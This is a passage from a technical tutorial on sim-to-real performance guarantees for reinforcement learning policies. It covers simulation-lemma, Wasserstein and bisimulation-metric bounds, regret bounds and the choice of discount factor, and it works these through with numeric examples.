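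$$\Delta \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, L_V\, \varepsilon_W.$$

Here $V$ is the value function in the test environment. The deployed system's value function need not be smooth, which helps because the engineer can examine only the simulator's. *SPiDR*'s version of the bound replaces the worst state with an average over the states visited in the simulator, and the Lipschitz constant must then come from the deployment environment.

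### Integral probability metrics

The classic lemma and the Wasserstein version are two cases of one inequality, which goes back to work published in 1997. Müller, in *How Does the Solution of a Markov Decision Process Depend on the Transition Probabilities?*, starts from a set $\mathcal F$ of test functions and defines the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in average that any of them detects:

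$$d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \big|\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f\big|$$

This is an *integral probability metric*. A value function usually isn't in $\mathcal F$, but dividing it by some constant may put it there. The smallest such constant multiplies the distance in the bound.

| Distance | Test functions | Factor for a value function $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Indicators of all events | Highest value minus lowest value |
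| Wasserstein | Functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1 | Lipschitz constant of $V$ |
| Kolmogorov (states on a line) | Indicators of "at most $t$", for every $t$ | Total rise and fall of $V$ along the line |

With total variation, the factor is at most $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$, and substituting this into the inequality gives the classic simulation lemma. A larger set of test functions increases the distance, but more value functions then fit into the set with a small factor.

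The extreme choice is a set containing only the value function. Zhou and colleagues use the resulting distance alongside the Wasserstein distance. The value-function distance gives a tighter bound and is better suited to statistical analysis, but it is harder to interpret and must be recomputed whenever the policy or the cost changes.

### How steep the value function is

The constant $L_V$ is rarely known, but it can be bounded using two constants that are easier to find. One is $L_c$, the Lipschitz constant of the cost. The other is $K$, the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, which is the smallest number for which

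$$W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid x), P(\cdot \mid y)\big) \le K\, d(x,y).$$

Start two copies of the system a distance $d$ apart. After $t$ steps, a suitable coupling keeps them within $K^t d$ on average, so their expected costs at that step differ by at most $L_c K^t d$. Discounting and adding up gives

$$L_V \le \frac{L_c}{1-\gamma K}, \qquad \text{provided that } \gamma K < 1.$$

When both environments have the same costs, the bound on the gap becomes $\frac{\gamma L_c \varepsilon_W}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)}$. Asadi and colleagues prove it in this form, taking $K$ from whichever environment has the smaller constant. They state the theorem for $K$ below one half, but the proof works whenever $\gamma K < 1$.

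If $K = 1$, errors persist, and the bound again contains the square of the effective horizon. If $K$ is below 1, nearby trajectories converge, as they do under a good feedback controller, and one of the two horizon factors shrinks. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K = 0.9$, the factor $\frac{1}{1-\gamma K}$ is 9.17 instead of 100. The total variation bound does not account for this kind of recovery.

When $\gamma K$ is 1 or more, the sum diverges and the formula gives no bound. The value function may still be Lipschitz, but it is not guaranteed to be. Wang and Blanchet (2026), in *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control*, give an example with no randomness and only one action. The state lies between 0 and 1 and doubles at each step until it reaches 1, so $K = 2$. With a discount factor of about 0.71 and a suitable Lipschitz reward, the value of state $x$ is $\sqrt{x}$,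 which is infinitely steep at 0. Moving the state from 0 to 0.0001 changes the value by 0.01, a hundred times as much, and the ratio is even larger for smaller moves from 0.

Over a fixed number of steps, the sum is always finite, but it can be very large. With $K = 1.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it reaches about 57,000 after 100 steps. Another option, from Wang and Blanchet, is to plan against the worst environment within a Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the simulator. Under their conditions, the resulting pessimistic value function is Lipschitz even when the ordinary one isn't, but the bound on its Lipschitz constant grows like $1/\delta$ as $\delta$ shrinks.

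The policy affects $K$ too. If it switches abruptly from braking to accelerating, two nearby states can lead to very different next states. The bound in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore includes the policy's Lipschitz constants. Zhou and colleagues don't need these constants when the policy is optimal in the simulator, because its value function is Lipschitz even if the policy changes abruptly, provided that the costs and dynamics are Lipschitz for each action separately and $\gamma K < 1$. This result is less useful for safety guarantees, because a policy typically maximises reward subject to a limit on a separate safety cost, so it isn't optimal for the cost that the guarantee is about.

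Müller applies such a bound to stock control. A shop pays a fixed fee per order, plus one cost for each unit it holds and another for each unit it owes to customers. The shop's optimal cost is Lipschitz in the stock level, despite the fixed fee. Without discounting, if the assumed demand distribution is a Wasserstein distance $w$ from the true one, the optimal cost over $n$ periods changes by at most $\kappa\, w\, n(n+1)/2$, where $\kappa$ is the larger of the two unit costs. For $n = 10$, $\kappa = 2$ and $w = 0.5$, the bound is 55.

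These bounds allow costs to be unbounded, as long as their slope is bounded. Quadratic costs, which are standard in control engineering, get steeper without limit, so the largest gap over all starting states can be infinite. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, handle this by dividing the gap in each state by a weight that is larger in states with higher costs.

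### A drifting position

In this example, a system's state is a position $x$ between 0 and 1, and the cost of each step equals the position. In the test environment, a controller moves the system a tenth of the way back to 0 at every step, so the next position is $x' = 0.9x$. Deployment adds a constant push of 0.01, so $x' = 0.9x + 0.01$. The system starts at 0, and the discount factor is 0.99.

In testing it stays at 0 and costs nothing. In deployment it moves to 0.01, then 0.019, and after $t$ steps it is at $0.1(1 - 0.9^t)$, which approaches 0.1. The discounted cost is

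$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t \times 0.1\,(1 - 0.9^t) = 10 - 0.92 = 9.08.$$

Here $\varepsilon_W = 0.01$, $L_c = 1$ and $K = 0.9$, so $L_V = 1/0.109 = 9.17$. The Wasserstein bound is $99 \times 9.17 \times 0.01 = 9.08$, which equals the true gap. The total variation bound is 99 because the two next states never coincide.

The bound equals the true gap here because the example was designed that way. Asadi and colleagues prove that the bound is tight for linear deterministic dynamics with a linear reward, and in this example the push always goes in the direction that lowers the reward. If the push were equally likely to go either way, on a track with no ends, the average position would be the same in both environments and the true gap would be zero, but the bound would still be 9.08.

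### When the cost has a threshold

We now keep the dynamics but change the cost to 1 whenever $x$ exceeds 0.05 and 0 otherwise, which is how one would normally write a safety limit. The system never violates this limit in testing. In deployment, the position is 0.047 at step 6 and 0.052 at step 7, and it stays above the limit from then on. The discounted cost is 93.2 out of a possible 100.

The environments are as close as before, but the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and the bound doesn't apply. An engineer could still apply it by mistake. The slope of this cost is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so an engineer who estimates $L_c$ from sampled states near 0 will get zero and wrongly conclude from the formula that the gap is zero.

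Noise in the simulator doesn't fix this. It can make the *average* value of the next state change gradually, but the value function still jumps where the cost does. Dann and colleagues state their Wasserstein guarantee with a condition on that average, but their proof uses the Lipschitz constant of the value function itself, and only the latter is enough. For example, if the simulator sends every state to 0.04 and the real system sends every state to 0.06, the average in the simulator is the same from every state, but the real system breaks the limit.

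One remedy is to smooth the cost by replacing the jump with a ramp that rises from 0 at $0.05 - m$ to 1 at 0.05. The ramp is never below the original cost, so an upper bound on the smoothed cost also holds for the original. The ramp's slope is $1/m$, and the bound becomes $9.08/m$. The widest ramp that still leaves the tested cost at zero has $m = 0.05$, which gives a bound of 182. This bound is vacuous, which is correct because the system is unsafe.

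The bound is loose when the system is safe. If the limit moves from 0.05 to 0.5, the true cost is zero because the deployed position never passes 0.1, but the widest possible ramp still gives a bound of 18.2. To certify a discounted cost of at most 10 this way, the limit would have to be at 0.91, about nine times as far out as the system ever goes.

A buffer around the unsafe set works much better here. Asadi and colleagues show that after $n$ steps the Wasserstein distance between the two state distributions is at most $\varepsilon_W(1 + K + \dots + K^{n-1})$. In this example that is never more than $0.01/(1-0.9) = 0.1$. Both systems are deterministic, so their positions never differ by more than 0.1. If the tested system always stays at least 0.1 inside the limit, the deployed one never crosses it. With this buffer, engineers can correctly certify a limit at 0.5, or even at 0.1, but not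 one at 0.05, which would be unsafe. They can enforce the buffer during training by shrinking the safe set in the simulator. The system then can't use the space inside the buffer, which may be where the task has to be done.

In a random system, the buffer is weaker because the Wasserstein distance is an average. A 1% chance of being off by a metre gives the same distance as always being off by a centimetre. With a buffer of width $m$, and $W_t$ the Wasserstein distance between the two state distributions at step $t$, Markov's inequality gives

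$$\Pr(\text{deployed system unsafe at step } t) \le \Pr(\text{tested system within } m \text{ of unsafe at step } t) + \frac{W_t}{m}.$$

With $W_t = 0.1$ and $m = 0.5$, the last term is 20% for a single step, and a bound on failure at *any* step has to add up these terms. If an engineer can show that the one-step error has a fixed maximum, not just a small average, and that nearby trajectories never spread apart, the much stronger result from the deterministic case applies.

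### Choosing the distance between states

The calculations above depend on $d$, the *ground distance* between individual states, but changing its units doesn't change the bound if the change is applied throughout. For the machine that fails, placing the two states 100 apart instead of 1 apart raises the one-step Wasserstein distance from 0.002 to 0.2 and lowers $L_V$ from 90.99 to 0.9099, so the bound is 18.0 either way. In someone else's calculation, it is worth checking that a Wasserstein distance computed on rescaled data isn't multiplied by a Lipschitz constant computed in the original units.

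The relative weight of different features does matter. Suppose the drifting system also has a temperature reading, which is always 0 in the simulator and 0.5 in reality and affects nothing. If $d$ adds the differences in position and temperature, $\varepsilon_W$ rises from 0.01 to 0.51 and the bound from 9.08 to 463, although the true gap hasn't changed. Total variation has the same problem. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can equal 1 even when the model gives exactly the right value for every policy.

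Giving the temperature a weight of zero brings the bound back to 9.08. This is valid only if the Lipschitz constants still hold for all states. If the temperature did affect the cost, two states at distance zero would have different costs and no finite $L_c$ would exist, while a small positive weight would make $L_c$ large. A constant estimated from data in which the temperature never varied would not reflect this effect.

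Asadi and colleagues tested how much the ground distance matters by comparing random ten-state systems with random models of them. When the reward was the state's index, so that neighbouring states had similar rewards, the Wasserstein error correlated well with the error in value. When the rewards were random, it had no advantage over total variation or KL divergence, because the states' numbering was then unrelated to their values.

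Changing the ground distance can make the formula usable when $\gamma K$ would otherwise be above 1. Suppose the state is a position $p$ and a speed $v$, with $p' = 0.9p + v$ and $v' = 0.9v$, and the cost is the absolute value of $p$. This system settles down on its own. But if $d$ is the difference in position plus the difference in speed, a difference of 1 in speed becomes a difference of 1 in position and 0.9 in speed one step later, so $K = 1.9$ and the formula fails. Counting speed 20 times as heavily lowers $K$ to 0.95 and gives an $L_V$ of at most 16.8. An error of 0.01 in position then gives a bound of 16.6, compared with a true gap of 9.08 when the error is a constant push. The drawback is that every error in speed also counts 20 times as much.

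The weights work when they roughly reflect how much each feature affects future cost. In the extreme version of this idea, one could define the distance between two states as the difference between their values. This makes $L_V$ equal to 1 but requires already knowing the value function. Bisimulation metrics avoid that requirement by building the ground distance from the costs and transitions.

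## When the states do not match: bisimulation metrics between environments

The simulation lemma assumes that both environments have the same states, and the Wasserstein bounds assume a sensible distance between states. Often neither assumption holds. A simulator may leave out variables, round positions to a grid or combine several real conditions into one. Suppose the real machine has a warning light that sometimes comes on when it fails. It then has three states ("working", "failed, light on" and "failed, light off"), while the simulator still has two. If the light affects nothing, both real failed states should count as equivalent to the simulator's failed state, and bisimulation defines this equivalence precisely.

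### Exact bisimulation, and how one probability destroys it

Two states are *bisimilar* if, for every action, they have the same cost and the same probability of moving into each class of bisimilar states. This definition is circular, but an iterative procedure can find the classes. It starts with all states in one class, splits any class whose members differ in cost or in their probability of moving into some class, and repeats until nothing splits. In the example, the first round separates "working" from the failed states. The two real failed states never separate, because both cost 1 per step and stay in the failed class forever.

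Now suppose a technician notices the light and repairs the machine with probability one in a million per step. The two failed states no longer have the same probability of returning to "working", so they are not bisimilar, and merging them is no longer valid. Yet this chance of repair changes the discounted cost of a failed machine by only about 0.008 out of 100.

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, make the same point with four states, only one of which can earn a reward. If that reward is zero, all four are bisimilar. If it is even slightly positive, two of the others are bisimilar only if their probabilities of reaching the rewarding state are exactly equal. Engineers estimate such probabilities from experiments, so the estimates almost never match exactly. Bisimilarity also treats small errors the same as large ones. A state with a failure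 rate of 0.001 is not bisimilar to one with a rate of 0.003, 0.9 or 0.0010001.

### A distance defined in terms of itself

Ferns and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no relation with a number. Written for costs, their distance between two states satisfies

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big\{ |c(s,a) - c(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s',a)\big) \Big\}.$$

The first term is the difference in immediate cost. The second is the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions, with $d$ itself as the ground distance. Two states are far apart if their costs differ now, or if they lead to states that are far apart.

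We can find $d$ by setting every distance to zero and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. After one round, the estimate is the difference in immediate cost. After two, it also includes differences in cost that appear one step later, and so on. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2005) proves that this converges to the same answer from any starting guess. If two guesses differ by at most $\Delta$ for every pair of states, their Wasserstein distances also differ by at most $\Delta$, so after one round the guesses differ by at most $\gamma\Delta$. This argument needs $\gamma$ below 1. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) addresses the case without discounting.

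The distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar, but it now changes gradually. If someone alters the model's costs by at most $\varepsilon_R$ and its transition probabilities by a total variation distance of at most $\delta$, the 2005 result limits the change in any distance to

$$\frac{2\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

for costs between 0 and 1. Raising the machine's failure rate from 0.001 to 0.003 changes the distance between its own working and failed states from 90.99 to 77.10, a change of 13.89. The formula allows 39.6.

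Published versions of the metric differ in scale. The 2004 paper multiplies the cost term by a weight, with $1-\gamma$ as the natural choice, so that no distance exceeds 1. The 2005 paper drops the weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a distance of 0.1389 in the 2004 version is 13.89 in the 2005 version, and only the 2005 version is in units of discounted cost.

Ferns and colleagues also tried a distance that is faster to compute and applies total variation to the bisimulation classes. They tested it on a five-by-five grid by merging states that lay within a chosen tolerance of each other and gradually raising the tolerance. At a discount factor of 0.9, the result jumped from no states merged to all states merged. The distance still relies on exact bisimulation to define the classes, so it keeps some of exact bisimulation's all-or-nothing behaviour.

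### Why the distance bounds the difference in value

Let $V^*(s)$ be the lowest discounted cost that any policy can achieve from state $s$. The main theorem is that

$$|V^*(s) - V^*(s')| \le d(s,s').$$

The proof is by induction on the rounds of the construction. Let $V_n$ be the lowest cost achievable over $n$ steps, and $d_n$ the distance after $n$ rounds. Both start at zero, so the claim holds for $n = 0$. Suppose it holds for $n$. The lowest costs over $n+1$ steps differ by no more than the worst difference for any single action, which is at most the difference in immediate cost plus $\gamma$ times the difference in the average of $V_n$ over the next states. By assumption, $V_n$ differs between any two states by at most $d_n$, so it is 1-Lipschitz with respect to $d_n$. The difference between its averages is therefore at most the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions,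 and the total is at most $d_{n+1}(s,s')$. Letting $n$ go to infinity completes the proof.

This is the earlier Wasserstein bound with $L_V = 1$, but it doesn't require knowing the value function or choosing feature weights.

Because the metric takes the maximum over actions, it can greatly overstate how much optimal values differ. In an example from the 2005 paper, the state is a number $s$ between 0 and 1. One action earns a reward of $1-s$ and moves the system to a uniformly random state, while the other earns $s$ and leaves the state unchanged. The distance between states $x$ and $y$ is $|x-y|/(1-\gamma)$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$, states 0.1 and 0.2 are 10 apart. But the best action from either state is to jump, after which their futures are identical, so their optimal values differ by only 0.1. The distance is a hundred times too large because it allows for a policy that stays put forever,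 which no sensible policy would do from these states.

### From one environment to two

The bisimulation metric described so far compares two states of the same environment. In a 2006 technical report on knowledge transfer, Phillips extended it to two environments by putting the states of both into one large MDP, with no transitions between the two halves. The ordinary metric on this *disjoint union* gives a distance between any simulated state and any real one.

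In *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs* (2010), Castro and Precup solve a small task and use the bisimulation distances between its states and those of a larger task to decide which actions to carry over. The metric allows for actions that no good policy takes. They found that this "pessimism" harmed the transfer, and they proposed variants to reduce it. Their guarantee covers only the small task's optimal policy, and it reflects the effect of one transferred action, not of following the transferred policy from then on.

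A distance between individual states doesn't immediately give a distance between whole environments. For that, Song, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes*, turned to the *Hausdorff distance* between sets. For each state in either environment, find the nearest state in the other, and then take the largest of these nearest distances:

$$H = \max\Big\{ \max_{s}\, \min_{s'} d(s,s'),\;\; \max_{s'}\, \min_{s} d(s,s') \Big\}$$

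A single number like this is useful for ranking candidate simulators, but it ignores where the system starts. If the simulator starts with a working machine, and the real machine starts broken but is otherwise identical, every state has an exact match and the Hausdorff distance is 0, yet the discounted costs differ by 90.99. A guarantee from a particular starting state needs the distance between the simulator's starting state and the real system's.

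### The generalised metric and its three properties

Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance directly between a state $s$ of one environment and a state $s'$ of another, with no union in between:

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big\{ |c(s,a) - \hat c(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid s',a)\big) \Big\}$$

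The direct definition gives the same distances between the two environments' states as the disjoint union, because every coupling in the formula pairs a state from one environment with a state from the other. But it needs fewer distances in total. Two environments with 1,000 states each have a million pairs across them, whereas their union has four million ordered pairs. The bound on the difference in optimal value also carries over, by the same proof. Tao and colleagues add properties that earlier work had used without proof or had not established.

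Symmetry means that the distance between the simulator and reality is the same in both directions. An engineer can therefore reuse the distances when a policy developed on the real system goes back into the simulator for further testing.

The triangle inequality covers three environments:

$$d_{12}(s,s') \le d_{13}(s,s'') + d_{32}(s'',s')$$

The triangle inequality lets engineers split a comparison into stages. One team can compare a fast simulator with a detailed one, another can compare the detailed one with field data, and the sum of the two distances is an upper bound on the distance between the fast simulator and the field data. For the machine, an intermediate simulator with a failure rate of 0.002 gives distances of 7.52 and 6.37 between the working states, and their sum, 13.89, equals the direct distance. The proof joins the best couplings for the two stages at the middle environment.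 Ignoring the middle state then leaves a valid coupling of the outer two environments, though it may not be the best one.

The same inequality separates different sources of error. Tao and colleagues show that simplifying a model by replacing each state with a representative at most $\sigma$ away changes the optimal values by at most $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, half the bound from an earlier analysis.

When both environments do have the same states, there is also a bound in terms of total variation. For costs between 0 and 1, it is

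$$\max_s d(s,s) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \max_{s,a} \Big\{ |c(s,a) - \hat c(s,a)| + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a), \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \Big\}.$$

This gives an upper limit without solving for the metric. It also confirms that an environment is at distance zero from itself. For the machine it gives 19.8, the same as the classic simulation lemma. The proof uses a simple coupling that leaves all the shared probability where it is and treats the rest as moving the largest possible distance. It also rounds a factor of $1-\mathrm{TV}$ up to 1. Keeping that factor gives Lobel and Parr's tight bound, which is 16.5 for the machine. The bisimulation distance between matching states is therefore never larger than the tight simulation bound for the same errors, and it can be smaller because a better coupling may exist.

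### The machine, solved by hand

The equations can be solved by hand because each side has only two states and no actions. Two failed machines have the same cost and stay failed, so their distance is 0.

If the tested machine is working and the deployed one has failed, their costs differ by 1 now. With probability 0.999 they are in the same situation at the next step, and otherwise both have failed. Calling this distance $x$,

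$$x = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.999\, x, \qquad \text{so } x = 90.99.$$

With the roles reversed, 0.997 replaces 0.999 and the distance is 77.10.

If both machines are working, their costs agree. The best coupling is the shared random number from the first example: both keep working with probability 0.997, both fail with probability 0.001, and only the deployed machine fails with probability 0.002. The distance $D$ satisfies

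$$D = 0.99\,(0.997\, D + 0.001 \times 0 + 0.002 \times 90.99), \qquad \text{so } D = 13.89.$$

This equals the true gap because, under this coupling, the deployed machine never outlasts the tested one. The difference in cost therefore always has the same sign, so summing the absolute differences gives the same total as summing the differences themselves.

This calculation uses the deployed failure rate of 0.003, and anyone who knows that rate could compute the deployed cost of 22.90 directly. An exact distance for one fixed policy is therefore rarely worth computing when both environments are fully known. It is more useful when the engineer knows only a limit on the deployed rate.

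In that case it is enough to guess the distances and check the guess. Ferns and colleagues show that the true distance is the smallest function that does not increase when put through the formula. So if a guess goes into the right-hand side and nothing larger comes out, for any pair of states, the guess is a valid upper bound. Here is such a check for every deployed failure rate from 0 to 0.003:

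| Tested machine | Deployed machine | Guess | Largest result from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Failed | 0 | 0 |
| Working | Failed | 91 | 90.9999 |
| Failed | Working | 100 | 100 |
| Working | Working | 14 | 13.999 |

The gap is therefore at most 14 for any failure rate in that range. A reviewer can repeat these four calculations without knowing how the engineer found the guess.

Iterating from zero has the opposite problem, because it approaches the distance from below. For the two working machines, the first round gives 0, the second 0.002 and the hundredth 4.65. A safety bound of 4.65 would be too low by a factor of three. Adding the largest possible remainder, $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$ after $n$ rounds, makes the bound valid, but that remainder is still 36.6 after 100 rounds.

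The drifting-position example from the discussion of Wasserstein bounds shows the benefit of deriving the ground distance as part of the bisimulation metric. The controller is the same throughout, and all numbers are for $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Push and cost | True gap | Wasserstein bound | Bisimulation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push, cost equals position | 9.08 | 9.08 | 9.08 |
| Constant push, cost of 1 above 0.05 | 93.2 | 182, after smoothing | 93.2 |
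| Constant push, cost of 1 above 0.5 | 0 | 18.2, after smoothing | 0 |
| Push equally likely either way, cost equals position | 0 | 9.08 | about 1.8 |

Nothing is random in the first three rows, so there is only one coupling, and the distance is the discounted sum of the differences in cost along the two paths. A threshold in the cost therefore causes no problem. (For random systems with continuous states, the 2005 theory assumes continuous rewards, and the suggested remedy is to smooth any jumps.) An irrelevant temperature reading would also add nothing to the distance. The remaining weakness, shown in the last row, is that errors in opposite directions cancel in the expected cost but not in the distance.

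All of this depends on defining the distance using the cost that the guarantee is about. Two environments can be at distance zero when the cost measures throughput but far apart when it measures collisions. A guarantee of eventual shutdown also needs conditions that a discounted cost may not capture at all.

### One policy or every action

The formula for the generalised metric takes the worst case over actions. To compare the environments under a single policy $\pi$, average the costs and transitions over the policy's choices and drop the maximum:

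$$d_\pi(s,s') = |c_\pi(s) - \hat c_\pi(s')| + \gamma\, W_{d_\pi}\big(P_\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \hat P_\pi(\cdot \mid s')\big)$$

This is the *on-policy distance*. Tao and colleagues prove that it bounds the difference in that policy's value between the two states, $|V_\pi(s) - \hat V_\pi(s')| \le d_\pi(s,s')$. The guaranteed limit on deployment cost is therefore the tested cost plus the distance between the two starting states.

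The all-actions distance leads to a different kind of result. Suppose a policy comes from the simulator, and a map $f$ assigns a simulated state to each real one, so that in real state $s'$ the system does what the policy would do in $f(s')$. Define the policy's *regret* in a state as its expected cost from there minus the lowest achievable cost. Tao and colleagues bound the worst regret in deployment:

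$$\text{regret in deployment} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma} \max_{s'} d(f(s'),s') + \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma} \times (\text{regret in testing})$$

Both regrets are maxima over all states. The proof goes from the best deployed cost to the best simulated cost, then to the policy's simulated cost, and then to its deployed cost. The first step adds at most $d$, and the second adds at most the regret in testing. The third adds at most another $d$ plus $\gamma$ times the sum of the two regrets, because the policy may not act optimally from the next state on. The regret in deployment therefore appears on both sides of the inequality, and solving for it divides the bound by $1-\gamma$.

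For the machine, the regret in testing is zero and the bound is $200 \times 13.89 = 2{,}778$, although no cost can exceed 100. The true regret is also zero, because the machine has no actions to choose between. At this discount factor, the bound is vacuous unless the distance is below 0.5, which here would require failure rates within about 0.00006 of each other.

The all-actions distance limits only the gap between *optimal* costs, so without the multiplication it is not a bound for the tested policy. Suppose a robot enters one of two identical rooms, A or B, and then stays there. In either room, moving carefully has cost 0 and moving carelessly has cost 1 per step. The robot always enters A in the simulator and B in reality. The rooms are bisimilar, so the all-actions distance between the starting states is 0. But training never visited B, and the policy happens to be careful in A and careless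 in B, so its cost is 0 in testing and 99 in deployment.

The on-policy distance between the starting states is 99, as it should be. The regret bound also holds, but only because it includes the policy's regret of 100 in the simulator's room B, which raises the bound to 19,900. A policy's behaviour in states that testing never reached can therefore ruin a guarantee even if the two environments are equivalent for an optimal policy.

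So an engineer who wants to certify a particular policy should use the on-policy distance, computed for the policy exactly as it will run. The all-actions distance is for decisions made before there is a policy, such as choosing a simulator to train in. It can also show that a safe policy exists. If the lowest achievable cost in the simulator is 3 and the distance between the starting states is 2, then some policy keeps the deployed cost to 5 or less, though not necessarily the one that training found. If the policy will keep learning after deployment, the on-policy distance won't cover the changed policy, and the engineer must either recompute it or use a bound for all policies, such as the simulation lemma with errors measured for every action.

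The regret bound is also limited in safety work because the policy usually isn't optimal for the safety cost. Its regret on that cost may already be large in the simulator, and the bound multiplies that regret by 199.

### Different sets of actions

The all-actions formula compares each action with the action of the same name. This is impossible if a simulator offers five steering angles and the real vehicle offers fifty, and misleading if the same name has different effects. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden proposed a *lax* metric in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (2008), which also matches up the actions. First define a distance between state-action pairs,

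$$\delta\big((s,a),(s',a')\big) = |c(s,a) - \hat c(s',a')| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid s',a')\big),$$

and then take the Hausdorff distance between the actions available in $s$ and those available in $s'$. Each action has to have a close counterpart on the other side, whatever its name. The lax distance still bounds the difference in optimal value. When both environments have the same action names, it is never larger than the strict version, because the action of the same name is always one of the candidates.

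Tao, Xu and You adopt this as their main definition in a follow-up paper, *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025). Anyone implementing it should use the Hausdorff formula from the appendix of their first paper. The follow-up prints one of the two terms with the minimum and maximum swapped, which can give two identical environments a positive distance.

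A lax distance of zero doesn't mean that a policy can move across unchanged. Suppose an electrician has swapped the wires on two valves, so that "open" closes the valve and "close" opens it. Each action has a perfect counterpart and the lax distance is 0, but a policy that carries over by name does the opposite of what it should. The bound in the follow-up therefore includes an explicit map $g$ from simulated actions to real ones:

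$$\text{regret in deployment} \le \frac{\max_{s'} d(f(s'),s') + \max_{s',a} \delta\big((f(s'),a),(s',g(a))\big) + (1+\gamma) \times (\text{regret in testing})}{1-\gamma}$$

If $g$ always picks the closest counterpart, the second term is no larger than the first, and the bound again has the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$. Tao and colleagues remark that when both environments share the same actions, leaving the action names unchanged typically satisfies this condition. It does not in the swapped-valves example, so it is safer to compute the second term for the map that the deployed system will use.

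### Tests on random and real environments

Tao and colleagues tested the regret bound on randomly generated MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to half of the states. They ran 100 independent trials for each discount factor from 0.1 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1. In each trial, they transferred a policy from one MDP to another and compared its true regret with their bound and with the 2016 measure from Song and colleagues. Their bound was above the true regret every time, as the theorem guarantees. The 2016 measure was not always above it, so it can't serve as a bound on the loss. Song and colleagues had used that measure to pick good tasks to transfer from, which doesn't require a bound.

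The follow-up repeated the comparison at discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The lax version gave a noticeably tighter bound than the strict one, especially at 0.9. Twice the largest distance, without dividing by $1-\gamma$, also stayed above the true regret in every trial. For the machine, this quantity would be 27.8 instead of 2,778. Tao and colleagues report this as an observation and do not prove it, and the trials are weak support for using it in a safety case. The trials used random MDPs in which each action can lead to half of the states, so the effects of a mistake soon fade, and these environments are unlikely to contain a permanent failure. None of the trials used a discount factor above 0.9, where the effective horizon is only 10 steps.

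They also tried the distance on a real wireless network that served a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone. They built hundreds of candidate simulators from operating data, computed each one's distance to the real network, trained a policy in each and then ran the policies on the real network. The loss in throughput rose roughly in line with the distance. A simpler measure based on total variation showed the same trend but separated good simulators from bad ones less clearly. This is good evidence that the distance can help choose a simulator before training. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the calculation kept only real states with enough recorded data and discarded transitions that left that set. The distance therefore doesn't cover what happens when a policy leaves those states.

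## Choosing the discount factor, and guarantees with no discounting

Every discounted bound depends on $\gamma$, and the person who computes the bound can usually choose $\gamma$. A low $\gamma$ gives little weight to failures that take a long time to appear, while a high one makes most bounds vacuous.

Both problems show up if the test machine never fails and the deployed machine fails permanently with probability $q = 0.001$ per step. As a share of the maximum discounted cost, the gap is

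$$\frac{\gamma q}{1-\gamma+\gamma q}.$$

The worst case for the simulation lemma has exactly this form, so the tight bound equals the true gap here. If a failed machine instead restarts after one step in both environments, the total variation distance is still 0.001, so the bound doesn't change, but the deployed machine is down for only about one step in a thousand.

| $\gamma$ | Effective horizon | True gap, permanent failure | True gap, machine restarts | Tight bound in both cases |
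|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 91% | 0.1% | 91% |
| Limit as $\gamma \to 1$ | Unlimited | 100% | 0.1% | 100% |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, an operator who accepts a gap of up to 1% would approve the machine that fails permanently, although it has a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps and is certain to fail eventually. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, the same operator would reject the restarting machine because of a bound about 900 times larger than the true gap.

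### Setting it from the length of use

*Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games* (Solan, 2000) traces the reading of $1-\gamma$ as a fixed chance of stopping at each step to Shapley's original description of discounted games in 1953. Under this reading, if a system will run for $L$ steps on average, and its chance of retiring doesn't depend on its age, then $\gamma = 1 - 1/L$ is exactly right.

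The rule often gives a much higher discount factor than engineers are used to. A controller that acts 50 times a second during an eight-hour shift takes 1.44 million steps, so $\gamma$ should be about 0.9999993. With a $\gamma$ of 0.99, the effective horizon would be two seconds. The engineer can still train the policy with a lower discount factor if that makes learning easier, because the guarantee only concerns how the finished policy behaves. But the bound from the simulation lemma needs the higher value. To keep that bound under 10% of the maximum cost, the worst-state total variation distance would have to be below about one in 13 million per step.

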